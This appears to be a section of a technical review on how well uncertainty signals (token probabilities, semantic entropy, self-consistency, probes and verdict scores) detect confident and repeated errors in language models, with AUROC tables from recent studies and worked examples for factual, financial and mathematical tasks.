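Confident errors are hard for any signal to detect because they look much like confident correct answers. Huang and colleagues measured how well several scores separated 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers for each of two models.

| Signal | Mistral-7B AUROC | Qwen3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
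| Mean token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement was almost useless for detecting errors, while token probabilities were still somewhat informative even though all of them were high. In a separate test on confident answers, a linear probe on a late layer of a further-trained Mistral-7B reached 0.804. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. This drop probably applies only to confident answers, since Phillips and colleagues found values of 0.75 to 0.88 for instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA as a whole.

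These AUROCs mean modest gains for a review team. Of Mistral-7B's confident answers, 25.4% were wrong. If the team reviewed the fifth with the lowest token probabilities, that fifth would contain about 30% of the errors, and the error rate among the remaining answers would be 22.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the reviewed fifth would contain about 37% of the errors, and the error rate would be 20.7% among the remaining answers, compared with 26.2% overall.

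Token probabilities also helped with GPT-5.4. The table gives AUROCs from Pawar and colleagues.

| Dataset (number of questions) | Discrete semantic entropy | Graded entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions (200) | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA (198) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| HotpotQA (199) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
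| SQuAD (200) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.678 |
| Financial summaries (171) | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| Questions on long documents (30) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques (154) | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.802 |

TopK adds the average entropy over the few most likely candidates for each token to the variance, across the ten answers, of their mean log-probability. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token for GPT-5.4, so the score used only the variance, but it still beat discrete semantic entropy on all seven datasets. CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the answer being scored by that answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples. Stacked is a logistic regression that Pawar and colleagues trained on labelled answers, with many token and similarity measures as inputs.

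Discrete semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the datasets. The embedding-based clusters may have merged different answers, so this result does not show that the method fails on GPT-5.4 in general. A one-digit change on a cheque, or "December 15, 2021" instead of 2022, barely changes an embedding, but a good entailment model should detect it. The datasets are also small, and on every one the confidence interval of the best method overlapped that of at least one other.

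Even TopK misses many repeated errors. Among questions with only one cluster, errors had a higher median TopK score than correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the errors, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative score.

Verbal signals appear to be weakest at detecting errors that persist under every rewording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods based on what the model states in words were the best at finding answers in which it expressed doubt and the worst at finding these persistent errors. Methods that read internal states found more of the persistent errors than of those that some rewording could fix.

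### Why models repeat errors

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the fact, or because training made it too sure of a guess. Kim and colleagues tested the first explanation by repeating each question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if any of these attempts gives the right answer and a "confabulation" if none does and the model never expresses doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, since a model can give a different wrong answer each time and never give the right one. The labels below are therefore "recoverable" and "unrecoverable".

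With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of errors were recoverable, 36% were unrecoverable, and in 2% the model expressed doubt at least once without ever being right. When an added instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", the unrecoverable share fell to 4% and the share with some expressed doubt rose to 32%. So the models could signal doubt about most of the facts they lacked, but rarely did so without the instruction. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining 4% on average, although their results varied greatly.

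Huang and colleagues investigated the second explanation by comparing five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Both versions answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Error rate among confident answers, base | Error rate among confident answers, tuned |
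|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. This is partly because tuned models are more confident in general, including when they are right, but the error rate among confident answers also rose by a factor of three to ten. Even so, confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of all the tuned models' errors.

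The exact factors are doubtful because the paper's counts conflict. Elsewhere it gives Qwen3-8B 92 confident errors before tuning and 924 after, a tenfold rise instead of a 35-fold one. In one comparison, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but a breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising on both datasets. Still, confident errors increase after tuning in every count. Without the chat formatting, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, but the base models' prompts included two worked examples that the tuned models' prompts lacked.

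Confident errors increased at each training stage in a series of published checkpoints for one Llama 3.1 8B model. The base model made 63, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised the number to 258. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 852. Over the same stages, the error rate among confident answers rose from about 4% to 13%.

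Huang and colleagues explain the effect of DPO by its loss function:

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), Δ measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.127 when βΔ is 2 and 0.018 when it is 4, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep raising the model's certainty about an answer even when it has no knowledge that would support the preference. This explains how preference training could create confident errors, but not the earlier rise during supervised fine-tuning.

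### Combining scores

Combining scores is the remedy with the broadest support. Bouchard and Chauhan found that a tuned weighted average of scores usually beat the individual scores in it. They put semantic entropy (SE) on the same scale as the other scores by computing 1 − SE / ln N, where N is the number of answers. For example, ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.898 and therefore a score of 0.61. If the served answer has a mean token probability of 0.90 and both scores have equal weight, the combined score is about 0.76. The best single score differed considerably between their datasets, so weights tuned on one task may not suit another.

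In Pawar and colleagues' 26 usable combinations of model and dataset, their Stacked classifier was best or tied for best in 11, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. The best of three Stacked variants came within 0.05 AUROC of the top score in 20 of the 26, though a deployer who has to choose a variant in advance would do slightly worse. They also tried a simpler rule, which uses entropy when there are several clusters and a token-based classifier when there is only one. It was best in only three combinations, perhaps because it ignores token probabilities whenever the samples disagree even slightly.

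### Sampling from several models

Sampling from a second model can reveal an error that the first model repeats. If one model gives the same wrong answer in all five samples and another gives the right answer in all five, the entropy over the ten answers is 0.69, compared with 0 for the first model's samples alone.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this with teams drawn from 15 models of 6 to 141 billion parameters. They split about 40 samples per question evenly among a team's members, took the most common answer, and used the entropy over all samples as the uncertainty score. For 586 teams of strong and similarly capable models, AUROC was on average 1.8% higher than when all the samples came from the best single member, and 5.6% higher than when they came from the median member. These gains are relative, so an AUROC of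 0.750 would rise to about 0.764 and 0.792, respectively. The smaller gain is the fairer one for a deployer who already knows which model is best. Of these teams, 92% beat their best member, compared with 81% of teams chosen for strength alone.

All the tasks were multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, for which software can compare answers exactly. Free-form answers would add clustering errors, and different models' writing styles might make those worse. The test also scored the team's majority answer. For a deployer who serves one model's answer, it is more useful to measure how many of the other models' samples agree with that answer, because the entropy is the same whichever model is right. A second model also does not help when both have learned the same misconception.

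### Rephrasing and higher temperatures

Asking the same question in several ways is easier than adding models, but the measured gains are small. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote three paraphrases of each question and drew eight answers to each. They also improved the clustering. They first merged identical and very similar answers, then used entailment for the rest and rechecked borderline pairs. They calculated AUROCs on 500 questions per dataset.

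| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | With rephrasing | With better clustering | With both | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 | 0.576 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 | 0.650 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.703 |
| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.719 |
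| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 | 0.849 |

Rephrasing alone made the ranking worse in three of the six tests, while better clustering improved it in all six. Adding rephrasing to the better clustering clearly helped only with Qwen3-14B on questions without a passage. P(True) needs only one extra pass, but it beat ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA with both models.

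Kim and colleagues' results suggest why three paraphrases did so little. For a typical recoverable error, only 17% of paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. If paraphrases succeed independently at those rates, all three fail 57% of the time for Gemma and 66% for Llama. Kim and colleagues needed about ten paraphrases before their labels stabilized. However, Tong and colleagues found that using more than three made their score worse, which they attributed to redundant or poor rewordings.

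A higher temperature also makes a model less likely to repeat the same error, but it makes correct answers vary more too. When Huang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, confident errors recurred much less often, yet the AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.535 to 0.548 for Mistral-7B. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the average AUROC of their Stacked classifiers from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA but reduced it from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA. A deployer would therefore have to tune the temperature on labelled answers from the task.

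### Training for varied answers

A deployer who can fine-tune a model can make its errors less repetitive. Li and colleagues tried two methods: supervised fine-tuning on several differently worded correct answers to each question, and DPO in which the preferred text is a list of varied correct answers and the rejected text is a list of near-identical ones. Both methods train the model to vary only its wording. They expected that the model would still vary its wording on facts it had learned well, but would also vary its meaning on facts it had not.

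The table gives each model's TriviaQA results for the variant with the highest AUROC, which is DPO for Llama and both steps together for the other two.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC after diversity training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.772 | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.816 | 69.3% | 69.5% |
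| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.839 | 58.8% | 52.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also produced two thirds of the gain for Qwen, so diversity explains only part of it. Mistral and Qwen made more errors after diversity training, which may cancel the benefit of finding a larger share of them. Llama with DPO had the best result because its ranking improved without a loss of accuracy.

When the threshold was set to let 80% of correct answers through, 33.7% of errors on NQ-Open also got through before training, compared with 19.0% after supervised diversity training. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

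Huang and colleagues propose changing preference training with a version of DPO that caps βΔ. Above the cap, the loss stops rewarding further certainty, and the cap is lower for questions on which the original model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, so the method mainly prevents damage from long training.

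### Grading and answer length

Software or another model assigned the labels in all these comparisons, and labelling mistakes can favour one score over another. Random mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on a visible feature of the answer, such as its length, can make a useless score look informative.

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each are correct. The grader marks every short answer correctly but rejects a quarter of the correct long ones because of their extra words. It therefore labels 400 short answers right and 100 wrong, and 300 long answers right and 200 wrong. A score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.62 against these labels, even though length is unrelated to correctness here. The same grading error inflates the AUROC of any uncertainty score that rises with length, such as one based on unnormalized sequence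 probability.

Response length may explain some of the results on SQuAD, where correct answers are short extracts from a passage. Pawar and colleagues found that length separated errors from correct answers there better than any other feature, and they warn that this may reflect the task's format. A classifier trained on such data could learn to flag long answers, which would be of little use if the deployed model always writes paragraphs.

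Answer length can also change which errors count as confident. Huang and colleagues studied a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model that answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, while its base model used about three. The full sentences included ordinary words such as "the" and "official", which have several plausible alternatives and so pulled the mean token probability below 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.95, the fine-tuned model had 13 confident errors and the base model had 186. With a cutoff of 0.80, the fine-tuned model had 1,473 and the base model had 1,341.

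Entropy has a similar problem when the same entailment model groups the samples and grades the answer, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If the model fails to recognize an unusual phrasing of a correct answer, it may put that answer in a separate cluster, which raises the entropy, and also mark it wrong. Entropy then appears to have predicted an error, even though the answer was correct.

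Human checks help only if they cover both answers marked correct and answers marked wrong. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues had found by matching names, and confirmed 493. They did not review answers marked correct, where name matching can accept a false sentence because it contains the right name. A deployer who compares uncertainty scores should have people grade a sample from both groups and calculate the AUROC of answer length alone. If length does nearly as well as the uncertainty score, the deployer should repeat the comparison among answers of similar length.

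## How the signals track reasoning errors

A factual question can have a one-word answer, but the answer to a reasoning question is usually the last line of a worked solution. Agreement between samples is based only on that last line, while token probabilities and probes can use the whole solution. A score that works well on factual questions may therefore work better or worse on reasoning questions.

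### What a chain of steps changes

An error in one step can make every later step wrong. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and the model never corrects its mistakes, a ten-step solution is right 74% of the time and a thirty-step solution 40% of the time. Models sometimes do correct their mistakes, so the real figures are probably higher, but a long solution still has many steps where an error can occur.

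Correct solutions can also differ on every line. One may add two amounts and then divide, while another divides each amount and then adds. Grouping whole solutions by meaning, as semantic entropy does with sentences, would take a lot of computation and could separate solutions that reach the same result. Researchers therefore usually extract the final answer from each sample and compute self-consistency on those answers.

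Finally, a right answer can follow from wrong steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. Most studies of reasoning errors grade only the final answer, so they count such a solution as correct.

### Calibration on science questions

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) generated 685,000 responses with 12 open models and scored each response in four ways. Including a separate test of single-letter answers, the study covers up to 20 models. Its seven datasets range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science questions (GPQA), on which responses averaged about 2,400 tokens.

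Only agreement on the final answer among ten responses was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, which had no correlation with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. Many models gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to accuracy. The fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, scores each token by whether its likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the scores. The product approaches zero for long responses, whether or not they are right. If every token scores 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens scores about 0.00004.

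The single-letter test suggests why P(True) failed. In that test, the models chose A, B, C or D, and Müller and colleagues used the probability of the letter as the confidence score. After instruction tuning, most models put nearly all the probability on one letter, though Mistral's were an exception. P(True) also depends on the probability of a label, so it has the same problem.

Reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed like those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. On the hardest datasets, however, the gpt-oss models' stated confidence was somewhat more informative than that of other models. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training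 but could not test this. The Magistral result is less certain because the model often failed to stop reasoning, so the researchers had to cut it off at 4,096 tokens and insert a sentence telling it to answer.

Agreement is well calibrated partly because of the test format. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and these yes-or-no judgments make up about 87% of all responses. Suppose seven of ten responses accept an option and three reject it. The seven each score about 0.7 and the three about 0.3. If the majority is right in 70% of such cases, the minority must be right in the other 30%, so the low scores are calibrated whenever the high ones are. A deployer who serves the majority answer never uses those low scores. However, agreement also tracked accuracy on the arithmetic questions, where the majority and minority answers can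 both be wrong.

Müller and colleagues compared the methods by calibration rather than AUROC. They did not test probes, and they excluded semantic entropy because it requires a lot of computation and because they consider it a method for individual claims, not whole responses. Their result therefore shows which of four scores best estimates the chance that an answer is right, but not which score would find the most errors within a review budget.

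### Unanimous errors on company filings

Wang tested error detection directly in the study of financial questions discussed earlier. Each question comes with an excerpt from a company filing. The model has to find one to three numbers in the excerpt, calculate something such as a growth rate, and show its steps. Wang served the greedy answer and sampled eight more at temperature 0.7. The served answer counts as unanimous if all eight samples match it.

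The table gives results for FinQA. The shares in the fourth row are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Unanimous answers | 82% | 36% | 72% |
| Wrong answers among the unanimous ones | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of all errors that were unanimous | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| AUROC of self-consistency, all answers | 0.651 | 0.820 | 0.724 |
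| AUROC of P(True), all answers | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.657 |
| AUROC of the probe, all answers | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| AUROC of the best single output signal, unanimous answers | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC of the probe, unanimous answers | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The differences in the fourth row explain much of those in the fifth. Llama rarely repeated an error eight times, so agreement ranked its answers better than the probe did. Qwen repeated most of its errors that often, and agreement ranked its answers worse than P(True) did. The table's output signals, P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities, were all much less informative on unanimous answers, while the probe remained nearly as informative for Qwen and Gemma.

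At the 20% review budget, the probe caught 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors and P(True) caught 37%. Self-consistency would catch about 40%, according to an estimate from the counts. Reviewing every answer on which the samples disagreed would take 18% of the answers and catch 38% of the errors, and the remaining 2% would be picked at random from the unanimous answers. But self-consistency requires eight extra generations per answer and finds almost none of the errors on which all the samples agreed. The probe caught 40% of those errors and P(True) caught 23%.

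The probe's advantage depends on the model. It was nearly as large for Gemma, but for Llama the probe caught 38% of all errors at the same budget, no more than a classifier that combined the four output signals. Wang also tried splitting the budget between answers that looked uncertain from the output signals and those the probe rated lowest, but this did not reliably beat using the probe alone.

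Wang sorted the unanimous errors by type and measured how well each type could be separated from unanimous correct answers. The table gives the range across models.

| Error type | What went wrong | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Right inputs, but a wrong operation or arithmetic slip | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Sign | Right size, but plus for minus or the reverse | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
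| Selection | A needed input is missing, for example because the model read the wrong year | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Scale | Off by a power of ten | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Abstention | The model says the filing lacks the figure | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The last two rows leave out Llama, which made too few of these errors. Computation errors are the most common type, at 38% to 53% of unanimous errors, and the output signals are close to useless for detecting them. Selection errors are easier to detect from the output, perhaps because neighbouring columns of a table are both plausible sources and the model's token probabilities reflect the choice between them.

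Two of Wang's controls suggest that the probe detects less about the model's reasoning than its AUROC might imply. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.625, so surface features of the text account for part of the performance. A probe given only the prompt reached 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous answers. Much of the signal therefore reflects question difficulty, and including the model's steps adds at most 0.04 to the AUROC.

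The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. Training a probe on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, a similar set of questions about annual reports, lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, as did the reverse. The transferred probes usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. Even a probe trained on TAT-QA had no clear advantage over those signals on that dataset, partly because each model made only 44 to 74 unanimous errors.

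### Verdict scores and probes on mathematics

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder compare a probe with a verdict score, a close relative of P(True) that uses the probabilities of YES and NO instead of True and False. The probe reads activations as the model judges its own solution, just before it gives its verdict. Both scores come from the same computation, but the probe also learns from thousands of solutions already marked right or wrong.

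The researchers tested three models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The table gives error recall when reviewers read 5% of the answers. The last column gives the highest recall possible at that budget, calculated from the error rate.

| Model and dataset | Error rate | Verdict score | Probe | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.0% |
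| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors, with a median of 7.4. The gains look small on MATH because a model makes so many errors there that 5% of the answers can contain only a small share of them. Nearly every answer that the probe selected from Llama's MATH solutions was wrong, compared with about four in five of those that the verdict score selected.

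The probe's advantage was less consistent at larger budgets. At 10%, the probe was ahead in all six cases, but the difference was statistically clear in only four. At 20%, the two scores were indistinguishable for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K. The probe's advantage in residual risk at the 5% budget was 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost between 0.040 and 0.270 AUROC compared with a probe trained on the target dataset. The largest loss was for Llama's probe on MATH, which fell from 0.865 to 0.595. A simple classifier using seven surface features, such as the solution's word and digit counts, reached 0.771 after the same transfer. The verdict score, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. Gulati and Wunder also changed the models' numerical precision and the maximum reply length between datasets, so the new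 problems may not explain the whole loss.

They also tried using more computation instead of human review, by drawing five new solutions to each selected problem and taking the most common answer. Applied to every GSM8K problem, this corrected 120 of Llama's errors, about half, but made 28 correct answers wrong. For the more accurate Gemma, it corrected 19 errors, about a quarter, and made 7 correct answers wrong. Voting therefore leaves most of Gemma's errors uncorrected, so catching them requires a person or another model. When only 10% of the problems got new solutions, choosing those problems with the probe raised Llama's accuracy by 1.2 points more than choosing them with the verdict score. For Gemma, the two selection methods did equally well.

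### Why a calibrated score can miss errors

Agreement can be well calibrated and still fail to identify many errors. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are unanimous and 776 of them (97%) are right. The other 200 have an agreement of 0.6, and 120 are right. The calibration error is only 0.024. Reviewers who read the 200 uncertain answers will see 80 of the 104 errors. The other 24 are among the unanimous answers, which all have the same agreement score, so reviewers can't use the score to find them.

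Agreement was not well calibrated on FinQA. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers, which count as 100% confidence, were right only 77% of the time, and this gap alone adds about 0.19 to the calibration error. Mao and Venkat (2026) likewise report calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.15 for self-consistency on Chinese exam mathematics and questions about cause and effect in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*. Müller and colleagues may have got better results because their models judged an option from a list in most responses, whereas Wang's models had to produce a number. Wang also sampled at a fairly low temperature and excluded unlikely tokens, which makes samples agree more often. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the FinQA labels are wrong, so a few of the unanimous answers marked wrong are probably correct.

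The studies differ in a similar way on P(True). Müller and colleagues argue that a score with nearly all its values at one extreme no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. But P(True) and the verdict score had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87 in the two studies of error detection. A ranking can use the difference between scores of 0.97 and 0.999, even though a calibration plot groups them together. The studies mostly tested different models, so P(True) may still be uninformative for some of them.

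A deployer can choose between agreement and a probe by resampling a few hundred labelled answers and counting how many of the errors are unanimous, meaning that every sample gives the same wrong answer. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which made only 13% of its errors unanimously, agreement may be enough if the deployer has the compute for the extra samples. For one like Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on the same task would find errors that more sampling is unlikely to reveal.

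### Scoring a whole solution

The reasoning may contain signs of error that the final answer lacks. The simplest score is the average token probability, but it can hide a single doubtful step. If 999 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.989. *GUT* (2026) therefore averages over short windows of tokens. With windows of ten tokens, the window containing the doubtful token averages 0.92 and stands out. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly found that the best estimate of a solution's reliability came from just five tokens.

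Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, count the tokens on which two models strongly disagree. The second model is usually a smaller one from the same family. Both read the finished solution, and at each position each gives its own probabilities P and Q for the next token. The disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy. Suppose that only "add" and "subtract" are possible at some position. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own entropy is 0.469 bits. The divergence is 0.531, which is above the threshold of 0.50 that the researchers set for Qwen2.5 models, so this token counts as divergent. If the second model had given 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would have been only 0.09.

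With m divergent tokens in the solution, the confidence is

0.95 − 0.09m, but never less than 0.05

A solution with three divergent tokens scores 0.68, and one with eight scores 0.23. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, which have more tokens that could diverge, so the number of divergent tokens may partly measure solution length.

Across eight open models and four mathematics datasets, the number of divergent tokens (m) had an average AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for scores averaged over all tokens. A second version raises the average token probability to the power m + 4, so that each divergent token lowers the score further. Its AUROC was 0.808.

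Li and colleagues emphasize calibration, reporting an average calibration error of 13.0% for the count and 32.7% to 42.4% for the averages over all tokens. But these figures may not apply to a deployer's own mix of right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B was right 76% of the time on one dataset and 9% on another, yet the calibration error of its average token probability was about 45% on both. One would expect this if the researchers had resampled the answers so that about half were right. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, so it is the safer measure here.

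The method also works when the provider hides token probabilities, because two outside models can read the solution. Li and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 models to score DeepSeek-V3.2 on four sets of contest problems. On the same solutions, the count was much better calibrated than DeepSeek's stated confidence. But stated confidence ranked answers better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 against 0.60 to 0.74 for the count, so it was the better choice for a fixed review budget. Asking for stated confidence along with the solution lowered DeepSeek's average accuracy from 57.5% to between 44.9% and 51.5%, depending on the prompt. Asking for it in a follow-up request would avoid that problem.

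A deployer who can read the reasoning can also score its wording. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares how often a model hedges with how often it checks its work. This comparison's AUROC rose with model size, from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

### Scoring the steps in order

Other methods follow confidence from one step to the next. Mao and Venkat argue that a model can sound certain in its later steps despite an early mistake, which inflates an overall average. For each step i, they compute a confidence qᵢ from the probabilities of the tokens most strongly linked to the previous step. They then update a running score:

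pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

where δ is between 0 and 1 and the first score is p₁ = q₁. Suppose that five steps have confidences of 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and δ is 0.4. The running score is 0.95, 0.73, 0.82, 0.87 and finally 0.90.

The doubtful second step barely affects the final running score. A plain average would be 0.84, so in this case the running score gives an early problem less weight than the average it is meant to improve on. Taking the minimum would give 0.40, and multiplying the five confidences would give 0.33. Either would send the solution to a reviewer sooner, although multiplication also penalizes long solutions. With Qwen3-8B, Mao and Venkat report a calibration error of 3.6% on exam mathematics, compared with 12.2% for self-consistency. They do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the score would find more errors.

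*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures uncertainty about the final answer after each step and passes a solution if this uncertainty keeps falling. The 73.7% of solutions that passed were 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the full set, whereas selecting solutions by their uncertainty after the last step alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points. If reviewers read the other 26.3%, residual risk would fall by the same 5.8 points. The paper also found that token probabilities became less reliable predictors of a correct final answer as the solution went on, and their calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. *STEP* (2026) scores the possible answers at each step, but it requires a fixed list of answers and may not help when correctness depends on exact calculation.

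A step can also be correct by luck. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) measures this risk by starting from the steps before a correct one, generating the next sentence ten times, and having GPT-5.6 check each version for errors. If four of the ten are wrong, the original step had a risk of about 40% even though it was correct. This takes too much computation for routine use, so the paper uses the measure to test an uncertainty score that needs less, and that score did respond to such risky steps.

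### Right answers from wrong steps

*Curing Miracle Steps* describes four ways in which flawed reasoning can end in a correct answer:

- The error may not affect what the question asks for, as with the sign of x when only |x| matters.
- The model may apply a rule without checking its conditions, in a case where the result happens to hold anyway.
- An invalid method may produce the right number by coincidence.
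- The model may write several confused steps and then suddenly state the correct result, which the paper calls a miracle step. In one case, it simply wrote x = 1003 without any justification.

A customer who needs only the number may never notice that a correct answer came from an invalid method, but a student learning the method or an auditor who has to defend the calculation would. Self-consistency does not protect against this, because ten samples can all reach the right number by the same invalid method. These flaws persist partly because of training. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), existing methods mainly reward a correct final answer and not the steps that lead to it.

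One remedy, used in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), is to compare many solutions to the same problem, keep the steps that most of them share, and remove the rare ones. This works when the solutions contain different mistakes. It would miss a mistake that most of them share, just as comparing final answers misses a wrong answer that every solution gives.

Another approach is to have a second model check the steps. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a solution into claims and has a larger model judge whether each one is supported, follows from earlier steps and helps establish the conclusion. It combines these judgments with a score from the answering model's activations. Compared with earlier methods, it raised AUROC by a relative 3.1% on average and reduced calibration error by up to 45%. But it trains the combined score to predict whether the final answer is right,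 so the score isn't trained to flag correct answers reached through bad steps.

The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a model to find the earliest flawed step and to mark the reasoning as flawed even if the final answer is correct. Flaws include guesses, skipped steps and misused theorems, as well as errors in logic and arithmetic. If users rely on the reasoning steps, a deployer needs labels of this kind to train a probe or set a threshold, because a probe trained on final-answer labels would learn to approve solutions that were right by accident.

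## Long answers and what the reviewer sees

A worked solution ends in an answer that someone can check, but a biography or a market report makes many claims, most of them usually true. Suppose a page makes thirty claims, of which 29 have a 5% chance of being false and one has a 90% chance. The average is 7.8%, compared with 5% for a page without the doubtful claim, and ordinary differences between pages could be larger than this 2.8-point gap. A reviewer who did receive the page would still have to check all thirty claims, because the average doesn't show which one is doubtful.

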